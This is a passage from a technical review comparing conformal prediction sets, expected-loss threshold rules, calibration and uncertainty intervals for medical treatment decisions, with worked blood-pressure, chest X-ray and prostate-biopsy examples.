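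But the permitted failures can fall unevenly on patients. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a 1.9 percent chance of the harm and the other half have an 8 percent chance. If the doctor treats nobody, just over 95 percent of patients come to no harm. That is enough to guarantee zero loss at the 95 percent level, and no smaller loss is possible, so the best policy at that level is to treat nobody. A 95 percent guarantee for each patient would require treating the higher-risk half.

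Kiyani and colleagues turn the theory into a procedure called Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC). The analyst uses a model's estimated outcome probabilities to compute the best utility any action could secure at each level of coverage. A single number, beta, sets how much utility to give up for more coverage. For each possible outcome of the new patient, the analyst assumes that outcome is the true one and finds the smallest beta at which the prediction sets cover at least a share 1 − alpha of the held-out patients and the new patient combined. The final set includes the outcome if the new patient's set at that beta contains it. Exchangeability guarantees coverage, and the utility guarantee follows from coverage. A poor model lowers the guaranteed utility, but the guarantee still holds at the stated rate.

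The medical test used a public collection of chest X-rays with four diagnoses. The researchers trained an image classifier on 70 percent of the images, calibrated on 10 percent and tested on the remaining 20 percent. Each patient received one of four actions, with these utilities:

| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
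| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

According to *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT generated these numbers, so they do not represent a clinical consensus.

One comparison method calibrated the model's probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility. It had the highest average utility, but it took no action in more than 60 percent of COVID-19 cases. With alpha at 2 percent, RAC took no action in less than 10 percent of these cases, and its average utility was less than 5 percent lower. RAC also had a higher average utility than max-min decisions based on three other kinds of conformal set.

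The 60 percent figure depends on the classifier as well as the decision rule. With these utilities, doing nothing has a higher expected utility than additional testing only if the forecast chance of normal lungs is above a threshold between 54 and 60 percent, depending on which diseases are the alternative. So in most of the COVID-19 cases, the classifier rated normal lungs as more likely than not. The test shows that RAC limits the damage from a classifier that often misses a disease, which is what its supporters want from it, but a better classifier would have caused less damage in the first place.

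### A guarantee for each action

An average over patients can also hide a risky action behind a safe one. Suppose that a policy treats 60 percent of patients, none of whom then suffer harm, and leaves 40 percent untreated, of whom 12 percent do. Only 4.8 percent of all patients come to harm, so the policy meets a 95 percent guarantee, but anyone whom the doctor sends home untreated faces a 12 percent risk. Zhu and colleagues require the promise to hold among the patients who receive each action:

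P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − alpha, for every action a

An analyst cannot calibrate each of these groups separately, because the prediction sets determine which patients receive which action. Changing the sets to correct coverage in one group moves patients into another. Zhu and colleagues give each action its own threshold and fit all the thresholds together, extending the method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès developed for overlapping groups. If the data are exchangeable, coverage is then at least the target for every action. If the data are independent and have no ties, the limit on how far coverage can exceed the target has the same form as in the earlier method, with actions in place of groups.

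The theory is weaker than RAC's in one respect. The max-min rule always gives a policy that meets the stricter condition, but a better policy may exist. The guarantee still averages over everyone who receives the same action. In the clinic with two kinds of patient, leaving everyone untreated therefore meets the stricter condition too, because all the patients are then in one group.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with 40 random seeds and alpha set to 5 percent. Their method made critical errors, meaning actions with very bad results for the patient, in 0.35 percent of cases, compared with 3.99 percent for RAC. In a separate check, their method's coverage for one rare action was about 93 percent, below the 95 percent target but above RAC's 87 percent.

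Much of the reduction in critical errors probably came from testing more patients. The new method sent 91 percent of patients for more tests, compared with 68 percent under RAC and 54 percent under the expected-utility rule. Its sets contained 3.4 of the four diagnoses on average, and RAC's contained 3.3, so neither method ruled out much. With the utilities in the table, a doctor who ignored the X-rays and ordered more tests for everyone would never choose the worst action for a patient. A low rate of critical errors is therefore weak evidence for a method unless its average utility is also good.

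### Losses outside the set

Value-at-risk does not reflect how bad the failures are. In the blood-pressure example, the 95 percent set runs from 111.5 to 158.5 and contains no harmful pressure. The max-min rule picks the option with the smallest worst loss, where a loss is a utility with its sign reversed. Within the set, the worst loss is 0 without treatment and 1 with it, so a doctor who follows the rule does not treat, whether H is 100 or a million. This is awkward for a view that draws much of its appeal from cases of irreversible harm.

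Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the prediction set but judge each action by its expected loss in the worst case. Suppose that a decision maker knows only that the outcome lies in a set S with probability at least 1 − alpha. Let in(a) be the largest loss from action a for any outcome inside S, and out(a) the largest for any outcome outside it. The highest possible expected loss is then

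in(a) + alpha × max(out(a) − in(a), 0)

To prove this, let q be the probability that the outcome falls in S. The expected loss is then at most q × in(a) + (1 − q) × out(a). This is linear in q, so it is largest at one end of the permitted range from 1 − alpha to 1. If out(a) is larger than in(a), the maximum is at 1 − alpha, which gives the formula; otherwise it is at 1, which leaves only in(a). The bound is exact because all the probability inside S could fall on the worst outcome there, and all the probability outside S on the worst outcome outside.

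With H = 100 and the 95 percent set, the formula gives 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 for no treatment and 1 for treatment. A doctor who follows the corrected rule therefore treats the patient.

Wang and Dobriban tested their corrected method on the same X-ray data, averaging over 20 random splits and converting the utilities to losses. With the original numbers, it made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. They then multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, so that taking no action for a COVID-19 patient carried a loss of 100 instead of 10. RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of alpha. The corrected method's average loss stayed stable and nearly matched the expected-loss rule's, and it made almost no critical mistakes. The correction therefore matters most when failures cause very large losses, as the formula implies.

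The derivation assumes the set has coverage of 1 − alpha at every x, but Wang and Dobriban use sets with marginal coverage and rely on experiments to show the rule still works well. If a patient's set misses the outcome with probability greater than alpha, the true expected loss for that patient can exceed the bound.

Wang and colleagues adapt the approach to data that arrive in sequence, where exchangeability may fail. Their method adjusts the sets after each outcome, so that long-run coverage approaches the target on any sequence of data. On four time-series problems, it had a lower mean loss than every method they compared it with, including the expected-loss rule and a version of that rule which corrects predicted losses using past errors. This is good evidence that when the model's probabilities are unreliable, sets can help even someone who cares only about average loss. The method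 still uses those probabilities to build its sets, so the result does not justify ignoring them.

### How alpha can drive the decision

Both Kiyani and colleagues and Wang and Dobriban leave the choice of alpha to the user, and that choice can determine whether the doctor treats the blood-pressure patient. The table gives the loss that each rule assigns to leaving the patient untreated. Treatment has a loss of 1 in every row.

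| Coverage | Set (mmHg) | Max-min rule | Corrected rule, H = 100 | Corrected rule, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 115.3 to 154.7 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 95% | 111.5 to 158.5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 96% | 110.4 to 159.6 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 104.1 to 165.9 | H | 100 | 20 |

Under the max-min rule, the doctor treats only in the last row. The decision changes at about 96.3 percent coverage, where the upper end of the interval reaches 160. Under the corrected rule with H = 100, the doctor treats in every row. With H = 20, the doctor following the same rule treats at 90 percent, is indifferent at 95 percent, does not treat at 96 percent and treats again at 99 percent, although nothing about the patient has changed.

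This happens because raising the coverage has two opposite effects. As long as all harmful pressures lie outside the set, the corrected rule gives them a probability of alpha, so a smaller alpha makes going untreated look safer. Once the set includes a harmful pressure, the rule treats harm as certain. At 99 percent coverage and H = 20, it therefore assigns a loss of 20 to a patient with a 1.9 percent chance of harm and an expected loss of 0.37.

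Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, give each possible outcome a score of zero or more, chosen so that the score of the actual outcome averages at most 1. A score of 20 excludes an outcome at the 5 percent level and a score of 100 excludes it at the 1 percent level. One fuzzy set can therefore exclude different outcomes at different levels instead of using a single alpha.

Such scores also limit expected losses. Suppose every pressure above 160 has a score of at least 50. The loss from going untreated is then never more than H/50 times the score of the actual pressure, so the average loss is at most H/50. This limit is 2 when H is 100. When H is 20, it is 0.4, which is low enough to justify leaving the patient untreated. But scores this high are valid only if no more than 2 percent of patients have pressures above 160, and the data have to support that figure.

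Choosing an ordinary set to fit the decision also removes the reversals. If the set contains all pressures up to 160 and its actual miss rate of 1.9 percent is used, the corrected formula gives 1.9 for an untreated patient when H is 100 and 0.37 when H is 20, so the doctor treats in the first case and not in the second. These figures are the patient's expected losses, and computing them requires the probability that the pressure will pass 160.

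## The case for acting on expected loss and calibrated probabilities

A doctor who knows that probability doesn't need a prediction set. In classical decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest *expected loss*, the average of its losses over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the patient's features. Hullman, Gelman and colleagues apply this standard to model predictions in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They treat a probability or a prediction set as a signal and judge it by how well a rational decision maker could do with it.

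### The threshold rule

Suppose that a harm of size H occurs with probability p, and that an action costing c prevents it. Acting costs c whatever happens. Not acting costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pH. Acting therefore has the lower expected loss when

p × H > c, or equivalently p > c/H

In the blood-pressure example, p is 0.0186 and c is 1, so the doctor treats when H = 100 but not when H = 20. The decision changes when the harm is about 54 times as bad as the treatment.

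The effect of treatment may depend on whether a person would have come to harm without it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out a version of the rule by Pauker and Kassirer that allows for this. Let B be the net benefit to someone who would have come to harm, and C the net cost to someone who would not. Treatment is better when pB > (1 − p)C, so the threshold for p is C/(B + C). In the example, B is H − 1 and C is 1, so the threshold is again 1/H.

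Djulbegovic and colleagues also adjust the threshold for imperfect treatments and for patients' preferences. With H = 100, the basic threshold is 1 percent. It rises to 2 percent if treatment prevents only half the harms, or if the patient minds the treatment's side effects twice as much as the doctor assumed. At a risk of 1.86 percent, either change reverses the decision to treat.

### Which summary a decision needs

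If the loss is linear in the outcome, the conditional mean is enough to make the decision. For example, a hospital might be able to care for a patient at a cost of Y or pay another hospital a fixed fee to do so. The expected cost of keeping the patient is mu(x), so the hospital need only compare mu(x) with the fee, however much costs vary. For a yes-or-no event, the conditional mean is the risk, and the threshold rule requires nothing else about the outcome.

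With other losses, the best decision depends on more of the distribution. Suppose each minute an operation runs past its booking costs four times as much as an idle minute. Booking one more minute adds the cost of one idle minute if the operation has already finished and saves four times that if it has not. Extra minutes are therefore worth booking until the chance that the operation has finished reaches 80 percent, so the best booking is the 80th percentile of the operation's length. If lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of 20, that is 117 minutes.

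Andrew Gelman gives an election example in a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* A model predicts that a candidate will win 49 percent of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A normal distribution with these figures gives the candidate a 37 percent chance of winning, although the 49 percent prediction alone would suggest a defeat.

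Simeone shows that, whatever the loss, someone who wants the best average result needs nothing from the features beyond the full distribution of outcomes given those features. They could also compute any prediction set from that distribution, but they couldn't recover the distribution from one set. This is why Hullman and colleagues regard the probabilities as the most informative signal that the features can supply.

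### What a prediction set leaves out

A prediction set does not show how probability is divided among the outcomes inside it. Suppose one patient has a 10 percent risk of some harm and another has a 90 percent risk. A set with 95 percent coverage for each patient must contain both "harm" and "no harm", so the two patients get the same set. If the treatment threshold is 50 percent, the doctor should treat only the second patient, but cannot tell the two apart from their sets.

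In the blood-pressure example, the 95 percent interval from 111.5 to 158.5 implies only that the chance of passing 160 is between 0 and 5 percent. With H = 20, the threshold for treatment is 5 percent, so leaving the patient untreated cannot be the worse choice. With H = 100, the threshold is 1 percent, and the interval does not show which choice is better. A doctor following Wang and Dobriban's corrected rule would use the full 5 percent and treat the patient, which is the right choice here. But the doctor would also treat a patient with the same interval whose real chance of harm was 0.1 percent.

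Under the expected-loss rule, outcome noise matters only through its effect on the probabilities, so a wide interval is not in itself a reason not to act. More noise can strengthen the case for acting. In the table, the average pressure stays at 135 and only the noise changes.

| Standard deviation (mmHg) | 95% interval for one patient | Chance of passing 160 | Expected harm, H = 100 | Expected harm, H = 20 |
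|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 119.3 to 150.7 | 0.09% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 111.5 to 158.5 | 1.86% | 1.86 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 95.8 to 174.2 | 10.6% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Treatment carries a loss of 1, so the patient with the widest interval is the only one the doctor should treat at both values of H. If the average pressure were above 160, more noise would lower the chance of harm and weaken the case for treatment.

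Hullman and colleagues also consider decision makers who have information that the model lacks. Suppose a doctor notices a symptom that is three times as common among patients who go on to pass 160 as among other patients with the same features. By Bayes' rule, the symptom triples the odds of passing 160 and raises the probability from 1.86 to 5.4 percent. With H = 20, that is just enough to justify treatment. A doctor who had only the interval would have no starting probability to update.

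### One patient and many patients

Suppose that the outcome noise is 12 mmHg, as before, and that the model's estimates also have an error of typically 2 mmHg that is the same for every patient. The typical prediction errors are then:

one patient: √(12² + 2²) = 12.2

average of 400 patients: √(12²/400 + 2²) = 2.1

The shared error does not average out, so with 10,000 patients the figure is still 2.0. An insurer setting premiums or a hospital planning its budget should worry mainly about the error in the mean, since the wide interval for one patient describes a risk that hardly affects the insurer or the hospital.

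The same is true of treatment decisions. Treating 10,000 patients like the one in the example gives a loss of 10,000. Leaving them untreated leads to about 186 harms, with a standard deviation of about 14, so with H = 100 the loss is about 18,600. If the risk estimate is right, the hospital is practically certain to do better by treating everyone, even though more than 98 percent of the patients would have been fine without treatment.

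The patient cannot average over 10,000 cases, so the usual argument for using expected loss in a single choice relies on axioms of consistent choice. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes expected utility as the only known theory of choice that satisfies all of them. One of these axioms rules out a kind of reversal that value-at-risk allows.

The earlier patient, who uses value-at-risk at the 5 percent level, chooses physiotherapy, with utility 6, over an operation that has utility 10 but fails one patient in ten. The choice changes if the patient has to plan before a scan that has an even chance of showing they need no treatment, in which case their utility is 10 anyway. A plan to operate if treatment is needed has only a 5 percent chance of ending badly, so its value-at-risk is 10, compared with 6 for a plan to use physiotherapy, and the patient plans to have the operation. If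 the scan then shows that they need treatment, they switch back to physiotherapy, although they have learned nothing about which treatment works better. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers the operation both before and after the scan. A very cautious patient might accept the inconsistency, but would have to explain why the scan should change the choice.

In his comment, Gelman also distinguishes small decisions from large ones. In a series of low-stakes choices, utility is roughly linear, so the expected value is usually enough. Uncertainty matters much more for one big decision that is hard to correct later. Expected-loss reasoning can account for this by using the full distribution and a loss that rises steeply for the worst outcomes.

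### What calibration guarantees

In practice, the doctor has only a model's estimates of risk. The estimates are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that about 2 percent of patients with an estimated risk of 2 percent come to harm. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this moderate calibration. Strong calibration, which they consider utopian, would require the estimate to be right for every combination of features. The two differ because patients with different features can receive the same estimate.

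Suppose a model gives everyone in the earlier clinic the average risk, 4.95 percent, when the risk is 1.9 percent in one half and 8 percent in the other. The model is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between the halves. With H = 20, the threshold is 5 percent, so a doctor who relies on the model treats nobody, for an average loss of 0.99. A doctor who knew both risks would treat only the higher-risk half, for an average loss of 0.69.

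If predictions are calibrated, a decision maker cannot use them better than by taking them at face value. Simeone proves this by grouping patients who receive the same prediction. Within each group, the stated probabilities equal the real frequencies, so the expected loss the doctor calculates for each action equals its real average loss. The action with the lowest expected loss is therefore the best single action for that group.

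Acting on calibrated probabilities does at least as well on average as treating everyone or treating no one, because those are also rules that a doctor could apply to the predictions. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, proved this for moderate calibration. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a weaker condition is enough. A model beats treating no one if the event rate among the patients it selects for treatment is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if the rate among the remaining patients is below the threshold.

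An inaccurate estimate therefore adds to the loss only if it falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the true risk. With H = 100, any estimate above 1 percent leads the doctor to treat the patient whose true risk is 1.86 percent. When an estimate leads to the wrong choice, the extra loss is H times the distance between the true risk and the threshold. The estimate's error is at least as large as that distance, so the extra loss is at most H times the error.

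Calibration can matter more than a small advantage in ranking patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models that predict 10-year cardiovascular risk, using 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham separated patients with and without disease slightly better than QRISK2-2011, scoring 0.776 against 0.771 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20 percent, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110.

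Medical researchers often compare models by *net benefit*, the share of all patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment minus a penalty for those it selects wrongly. At a threshold t, each wrong selection counts t/(1 − t) as much as a correct one, or a quarter as much when t is 20 percent. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and lists a calibration plot and a measure such as net benefit among the few essential ones.

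### When the probabilities or losses are in doubt

The most practical objection is that a model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. Overly complex models tend to give estimates that are too extreme, and a model from a hospital where a disease is common may overestimate risk elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration, but this required knowing their outcomes.

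Checking calibration also takes a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. When the risk is 1.86 percent, getting 200 events takes nearly 11,000 patients. Conformal prediction can guarantee average coverage with far fewer patients, but a change in the population undermines its guarantee too.

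A doctor choosing between two actions doesn't need to know each loss, so the objection that nobody knows the losses is weaker than it seems. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out that the four utilities, for treating or not treating people with and without the disease, affect the choice only through the threshold. In the blood-pressure example, the doctor only has to judge whether the harm is more than 54 times as bad as the treatment. Two patients who disagree about this can use the same probability with different thresholds. Clinicians already vary their thresholds by disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

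The decision maker still has to choose a threshold. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the action. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the classic threshold model because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those observed in practice. They suggest that people may not follow expected utility, and that analysts may also have applied the model to the wrong kind of problem or ignored patients' values. Decision rules based on sets have the same difficulty, because the max-min rule and the corrected rule also use losses.

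A third objection is that some harms are too serious to be offset in an average. The expected-loss rule partly answers this because it minimises each patient's own expected loss, so it does not sacrifice one patient for another when treatment is not scarce. In the clinic with two risk groups, a doctor who knows the risks and follows the rule treats the higher-risk half, who went untreated under the 95 percent guarantee across all patients.

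Someone who fears severe outcomes can also give them extra weight without discarding the probabilities. Simeone describes *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average loss in the worst fraction alpha of cases. With alpha at 5 percent, the worst cases for an untreated blood-pressure patient include the whole 1.86 percent chance of harm, so the average loss in those cases is 0.0186 × H / 0.05. That is 37 when H is 100 and 7.4 when H is 20, so a doctor using this measure treats in both cases. A doctor using ordinary value-at-risk at the same level treats in neither. Calculating conditional value-at-risk requires the probability of harm, as calculating expected loss does.

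### Combining conformal guarantees with expected loss

*Conformal predictive distributions* extend conformal prediction from one coverage level to all levels at once. Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* that these distributions show the relative plausibility of the values inside an interval, which the interval alone does not. In a simple version, the analyst adds each of the n held-out errors, with its sign, to the new patient's prediction and gives each resulting value a probability of 1/(n + 1). The remaining 1/(n + 1) has no definite place and could lie beyond either end. If the data are exchangeable, the outcome falls below the 10th percentile about 10 percent of the time, below the 20th about 20 percent, and so on.

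Estimating the probability of a rare harm requires a large calibration set. In the earlier hospital example, the largest error among the 19 held-out patients was 27.1 mmHg. If that patient's pressure was above the prediction, then for a new patient with a predicted pressure of 135, one of the 19 values lies above 160. The distribution then puts the chance of passing 160 between 5 and 10 percent, far above the true 1.86 percent, and with H = 20 that would favour an unnecessary treatment. With 999 held-out patients, about 19 values would lie above 160, and the range would be 1.9 to 2.0 percent.

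The signs of the errors matter too. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that many different distributions are compatible with the same nested family of prediction sets. In the blood-pressure example, intervals centred on 135 show that 3.7 percent of patients are more than 25 mmHg from the average, but not how many of those patients are above it.

Like conformal intervals, these distributions are valid only on average over patients. In the earlier example, half of the patients have noise of 1 and half have noise of 3. If harm occurs when an outcome is more than 4 above its prediction, a distribution built from everyone's errors gives each patient a 4.6 percent risk. The true risk is about 9.1 percent for patients with noise of 3 and almost zero for the others. With a 5 percent threshold, the doctor would treat nobody, although half of the patients should be treated.

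In *Conformal predictive decision making*, Vovk and Bendtsen (2017) use the distributions to choose actions. For each action, their algorithm replaces every past outcome with the utility the action would have had, then builds a predictive distribution for the new case's utility. It selects the action whose distribution has the highest average. They tested it on mushrooms, with a utility of 1 for eating an edible one, −10 for eating a poisonous one, 0 for leaving an edible one and 1 for leaving a poisonous one. With these utilities, a mushroom is worth eating only if the probability that it is edible exceeds 11/12.

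With small training sets, the algorithm had a higher average utility than a rule of eating every mushroom that a simple model classified as edible, and the advantage shrank as the sets grew. This is a weak test, because the comparison rule did not account for the danger of poisoning. Vovk and Bendtsen also proved that, with a suitable predictive system, the algorithm's choices approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, but they give no guarantee for small samples. Lanngren, Toremark and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Decision Making*, used stronger comparison methods on synthetic data. An online version generally did worse than Bayesian decisions and decisions from point predictions, while an inductive version, which needs less computation, consistently did better than both.

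Another approach is to measure calibration by its effect on decisions. If a model estimates a risk of 3 percent when the true figure is 1.86 percent, an ordinary calibration measure records an error, but a doctor using a threshold of either 1 or 5 percent would make the same choice with both figures. Hullman and colleagues discuss measures that count only losses from worse decisions. One of these, by Hu and Wu, is the most that a decision maker could gain by recalibrating the predictions, in any decision problem whose payoffs lie within a fixed range. A model that scores well on this measure is safe to use even when its developers do not know what decisions people will make with it.

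*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) calibrates decisions directly, without prediction sets, by adjusting how cautious a system is as losses come in. The method keeps average loss low over time even if the data are not exchangeable, and the researchers tested it on robot navigation around people, stock trading and manufacturing. Because it relies on feedback from past losses, it suits frequent, recoverable decisions better than a single choice about a patient.

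## The case for showing the uncertainty in the estimated risk

The expected-loss rule needs a risk for each patient, which a model can only estimate. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that clinical models should report how uncertain each estimate is, usually as a 95 percent interval. Most models report a single number, but CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, also gives an interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693.

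### What the interval contains and leaves out

This is a confidence interval for the conditional mean, so it reflects the estimation error from a limited sample but not outcome noise. Even a doctor who knew the risk was exactly 0.59 could not say whether this patient would avoid death and severe disability.

Riley and colleagues use simulated data to show how sample size affects the uncertainty in estimated risk. Only one of the 11 candidate features is related to the outcome. They fitted models to samples of 50, 100, 385, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people. For each model, they plotted 1,000 plausible risk estimates for each of nine people, whose true risks ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. With the smaller samples, the estimates for one person often ranged from 0 to 1.

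The interval also leaves out bias from a wrong model or a different population. In their ovarian cancer experiment, Barreñada and colleagues counted how often models led to different decisions about surgery at a risk threshold of 0.1. When models trained on 10,000 patients differed only in their samples, an average of 1 percent led to a different decision from the majority for a given patient. When the modelling methods, measurements and hospitals varied too, 11 percent did, almost as many as the 12 percent with 400 training patients.

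### How analysts compute it

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to get the log-odds of the event, ln(risk/(1 − risk)). Standard software also estimates how much the coefficients would vary between samples, which gives a standard error for the patient's log-odds. The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts both ends back to risks. The CRASH patient's log-odds are 0.36, and the reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.23. Counting outcomes among 77 patients with the same risk would estimate that risk about as precisely.

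The bootstrap works with any type of model:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole model-building process on the new sample, including any selection of features.
3. Record the new model's risk for the patient in question.
4. Do this many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded risks.

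Riley and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap models to compare two versions of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. One version used 40,830 patients from GUSTO, a large clinical trial, and the other used a random 500 of them. For one patient, the version that used 500 patients gave a risk of 0.24 with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. That is roughly as precise as estimating the risk from the proportion of deaths among 11 patients.

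A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for the coefficients and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Each set of coefficients implies a risk for the patient, so the posterior also gives a distribution for that risk. If the model and the prior are right, the risk has a 95 percent probability of lying in the middle 95 percent of its distribution.

In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) tested such intervals on synthetic populations with known risks. Average coverage was between 92 and 96 percent across several priors and sample sizes. But when the model had the wrong form, they counted an interval as correct if it contained the best risk estimate a model of that form could give. Their results therefore don't show that the intervals contain patients' true risks in that case.

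A validation study can reveal some of this bias. Researchers apply the model to new patients, plot a curve of observed against estimated risks, and compute a confidence interval around the curve. In one validation of a model of breast cancer recurrence, the interval for patients with an estimated risk of 0.2 ran from about 0.25 to 0.45. The model probably underestimated their risk, and an interval computed from the development sample could not have revealed this. However, the validation interval describes everyone with the same estimate, whatever their features.

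### Five reasons for reporting it

Riley and colleagues give five overlapping reasons for showing the uncertainty in an estimated risk. An interval gives a fuller picture than a single number, as it does for a drug's effect in a trial. It helps hospitals and policy makers decide whether to adopt a model or ask for more research. Reviewers and guideline bodies can use it to spot models built on too little data. It can show that a model is unreliable for some groups of patients. It also helps doctors answer patients who ask how certain the estimated risk is.

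For judging a model's quality, a published summary of interval widths would work nearly as well as showing an interval at the bedside. Some direct evidence supports the argument about groups. Riley and colleagues cite a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues that estimates the risk that cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups, a difference that would not have been visible from single numbers.

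The evidence on what patients want comes from conversations with patient groups. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70 percent chance of survival and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought an interval might have led to different treatment. These conversations show that some patients want to know the uncertainty, but not how many do.

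Riley and colleagues do not recommend showing intervals to every patient. A doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by saying that, of 100 people like the patient, about 30 will die within five years. The patient already does not know whether they will be among those 30. An interval around the 0.3 adds doubt about the number itself, so the patient has to think about the probability of a probability. According to guidance on decision aids, this may be distressing and hard to understand.

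Patients can also make different decisions based on the same interval. Suppose two men each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. One, aged 85 with several other illnesses, might see no need for a biopsy, while the other, aged 40 and healthy, might worry about the upper end and ask for more tests.

Even careful wording can make an average rate sound like a count of actual outcomes. In the breast cancer study, the interval for patients with an estimated risk of 0.8 ran from 0.78 to 1.00. That interval is for the average rate in a very large group, but Riley and colleagues suggest telling such a patient that, of 100 people with the same estimate, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence. If the average rate were 78 percent, the number of recurrences in a group of 100 would usually be between 70 and 86.

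### When averaging over the uncertainty changes the decision

Suppose a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 0.05. In an example from Riley and colleagues, the fitted equation gives a risk of 0.051, so he would have the biopsy. But the bootstrap distribution of his risk has a mean of 0.047, and he would not have the biopsy if he based his decision on that mean.

The mean is the right number to use because expected loss is proportional to risk. If a biopsy has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer a loss of 20, skipping the biopsy at risk r has an expected loss of 20r. The average of 20r over the plausible values of r is 20 times the mean risk. With a mean of 0.047, the expected loss is 0.94, slightly less than the loss from the biopsy. The decision has changed, but the wrong choice would add only 0.06 to his expected loss.

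Sadatsafavi and Riley explain why the mean risk can differ from the risk the equation gives. When the uncertainty in the log-odds is bell-shaped, the equation gives the median risk. For a low risk, an upward error in the log-odds raises the risk by more than an equal downward error lowers it, so the mean is higher than the median. If the man's log-odds had a standard error of 0.5, a median risk of 0.051 would correspond to a mean of about 0.057. In general, averaging over this uncertainty moves the estimated risk towards 0.5.

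In the prostate example, the estimated risk fell instead. Averaging the bootstrap estimates gave a mean of 0.047, which was above their median of 0.043, as expected. But the bootstrap distribution was centered below the equation's estimate. Statisticians often treat such a gap as a sign of bias in the fitting method and correct for it by moving the estimate in the opposite direction, which here would give 0.055. The example shows that accounting for uncertainty can reverse a decision near a threshold, but it is weak evidence that this man should skip the biopsy.

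Sadatsafavi and Riley provide better evidence for averaging. In simulations with the heart-attack data, they compared the net benefit of decisions based on the equation with that of decisions based on the posterior mean. With 250 patients, a treatment threshold of 2 percent and no shrinkage of the coefficients, averaging helped as much as increasing the sample to 520. With a mild shrinkage prior, it helped as much as increasing the sample to 327. The gains were smaller in larger samples, and in a separate set of synthetic populations averaging was slightly harmful at the highest threshold.

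The choice of prior can change the estimated risk more than averaging does. For one example patient, averaging raised the estimated risk by 0.004 under each of four priors. The four averaged risks ranged from 0.036 to 0.048, on both sides of a plausible threshold of 0.04.

### Why the spread does not change today's choice

Once a patient's risk has been averaged over the uncertainty, the spread around that average does not change the expected loss of either action. A patient whose risk is known to be 4 percent should therefore get the same treatment today as one whose risk is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent.

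Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, apply this argument to choosing between prediction models. They imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. Past data suggest that one bus arrives on time 70 percent of the time and the other 67 percent. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician has to take one of the buses and should take the first.

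Waiting for certainty can do harm. The main example is a hypothetical model that predicts high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men. At a risk threshold of 10 percent, it would spare a net 9 in every 100 men a biopsy, but its advantage over giving everyone a biopsy narrowly misses statistical significance. A study with a reasonable chance of reaching significance would need four or five times as many men, and at a threshold of 5 percent even 250,000 would be too few. In the meantime, doctors would continue to perform unnecessary biopsies.

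This objection weakens Riley and colleagues' case less than it seems to, because they accept that a single estimate may guide the decision. They also quote Vickers and colleagues' own remark that a decision maker may also want to know how much confidence to have in that estimate. Both groups think low confidence can justify more research.

### What the spread is good for

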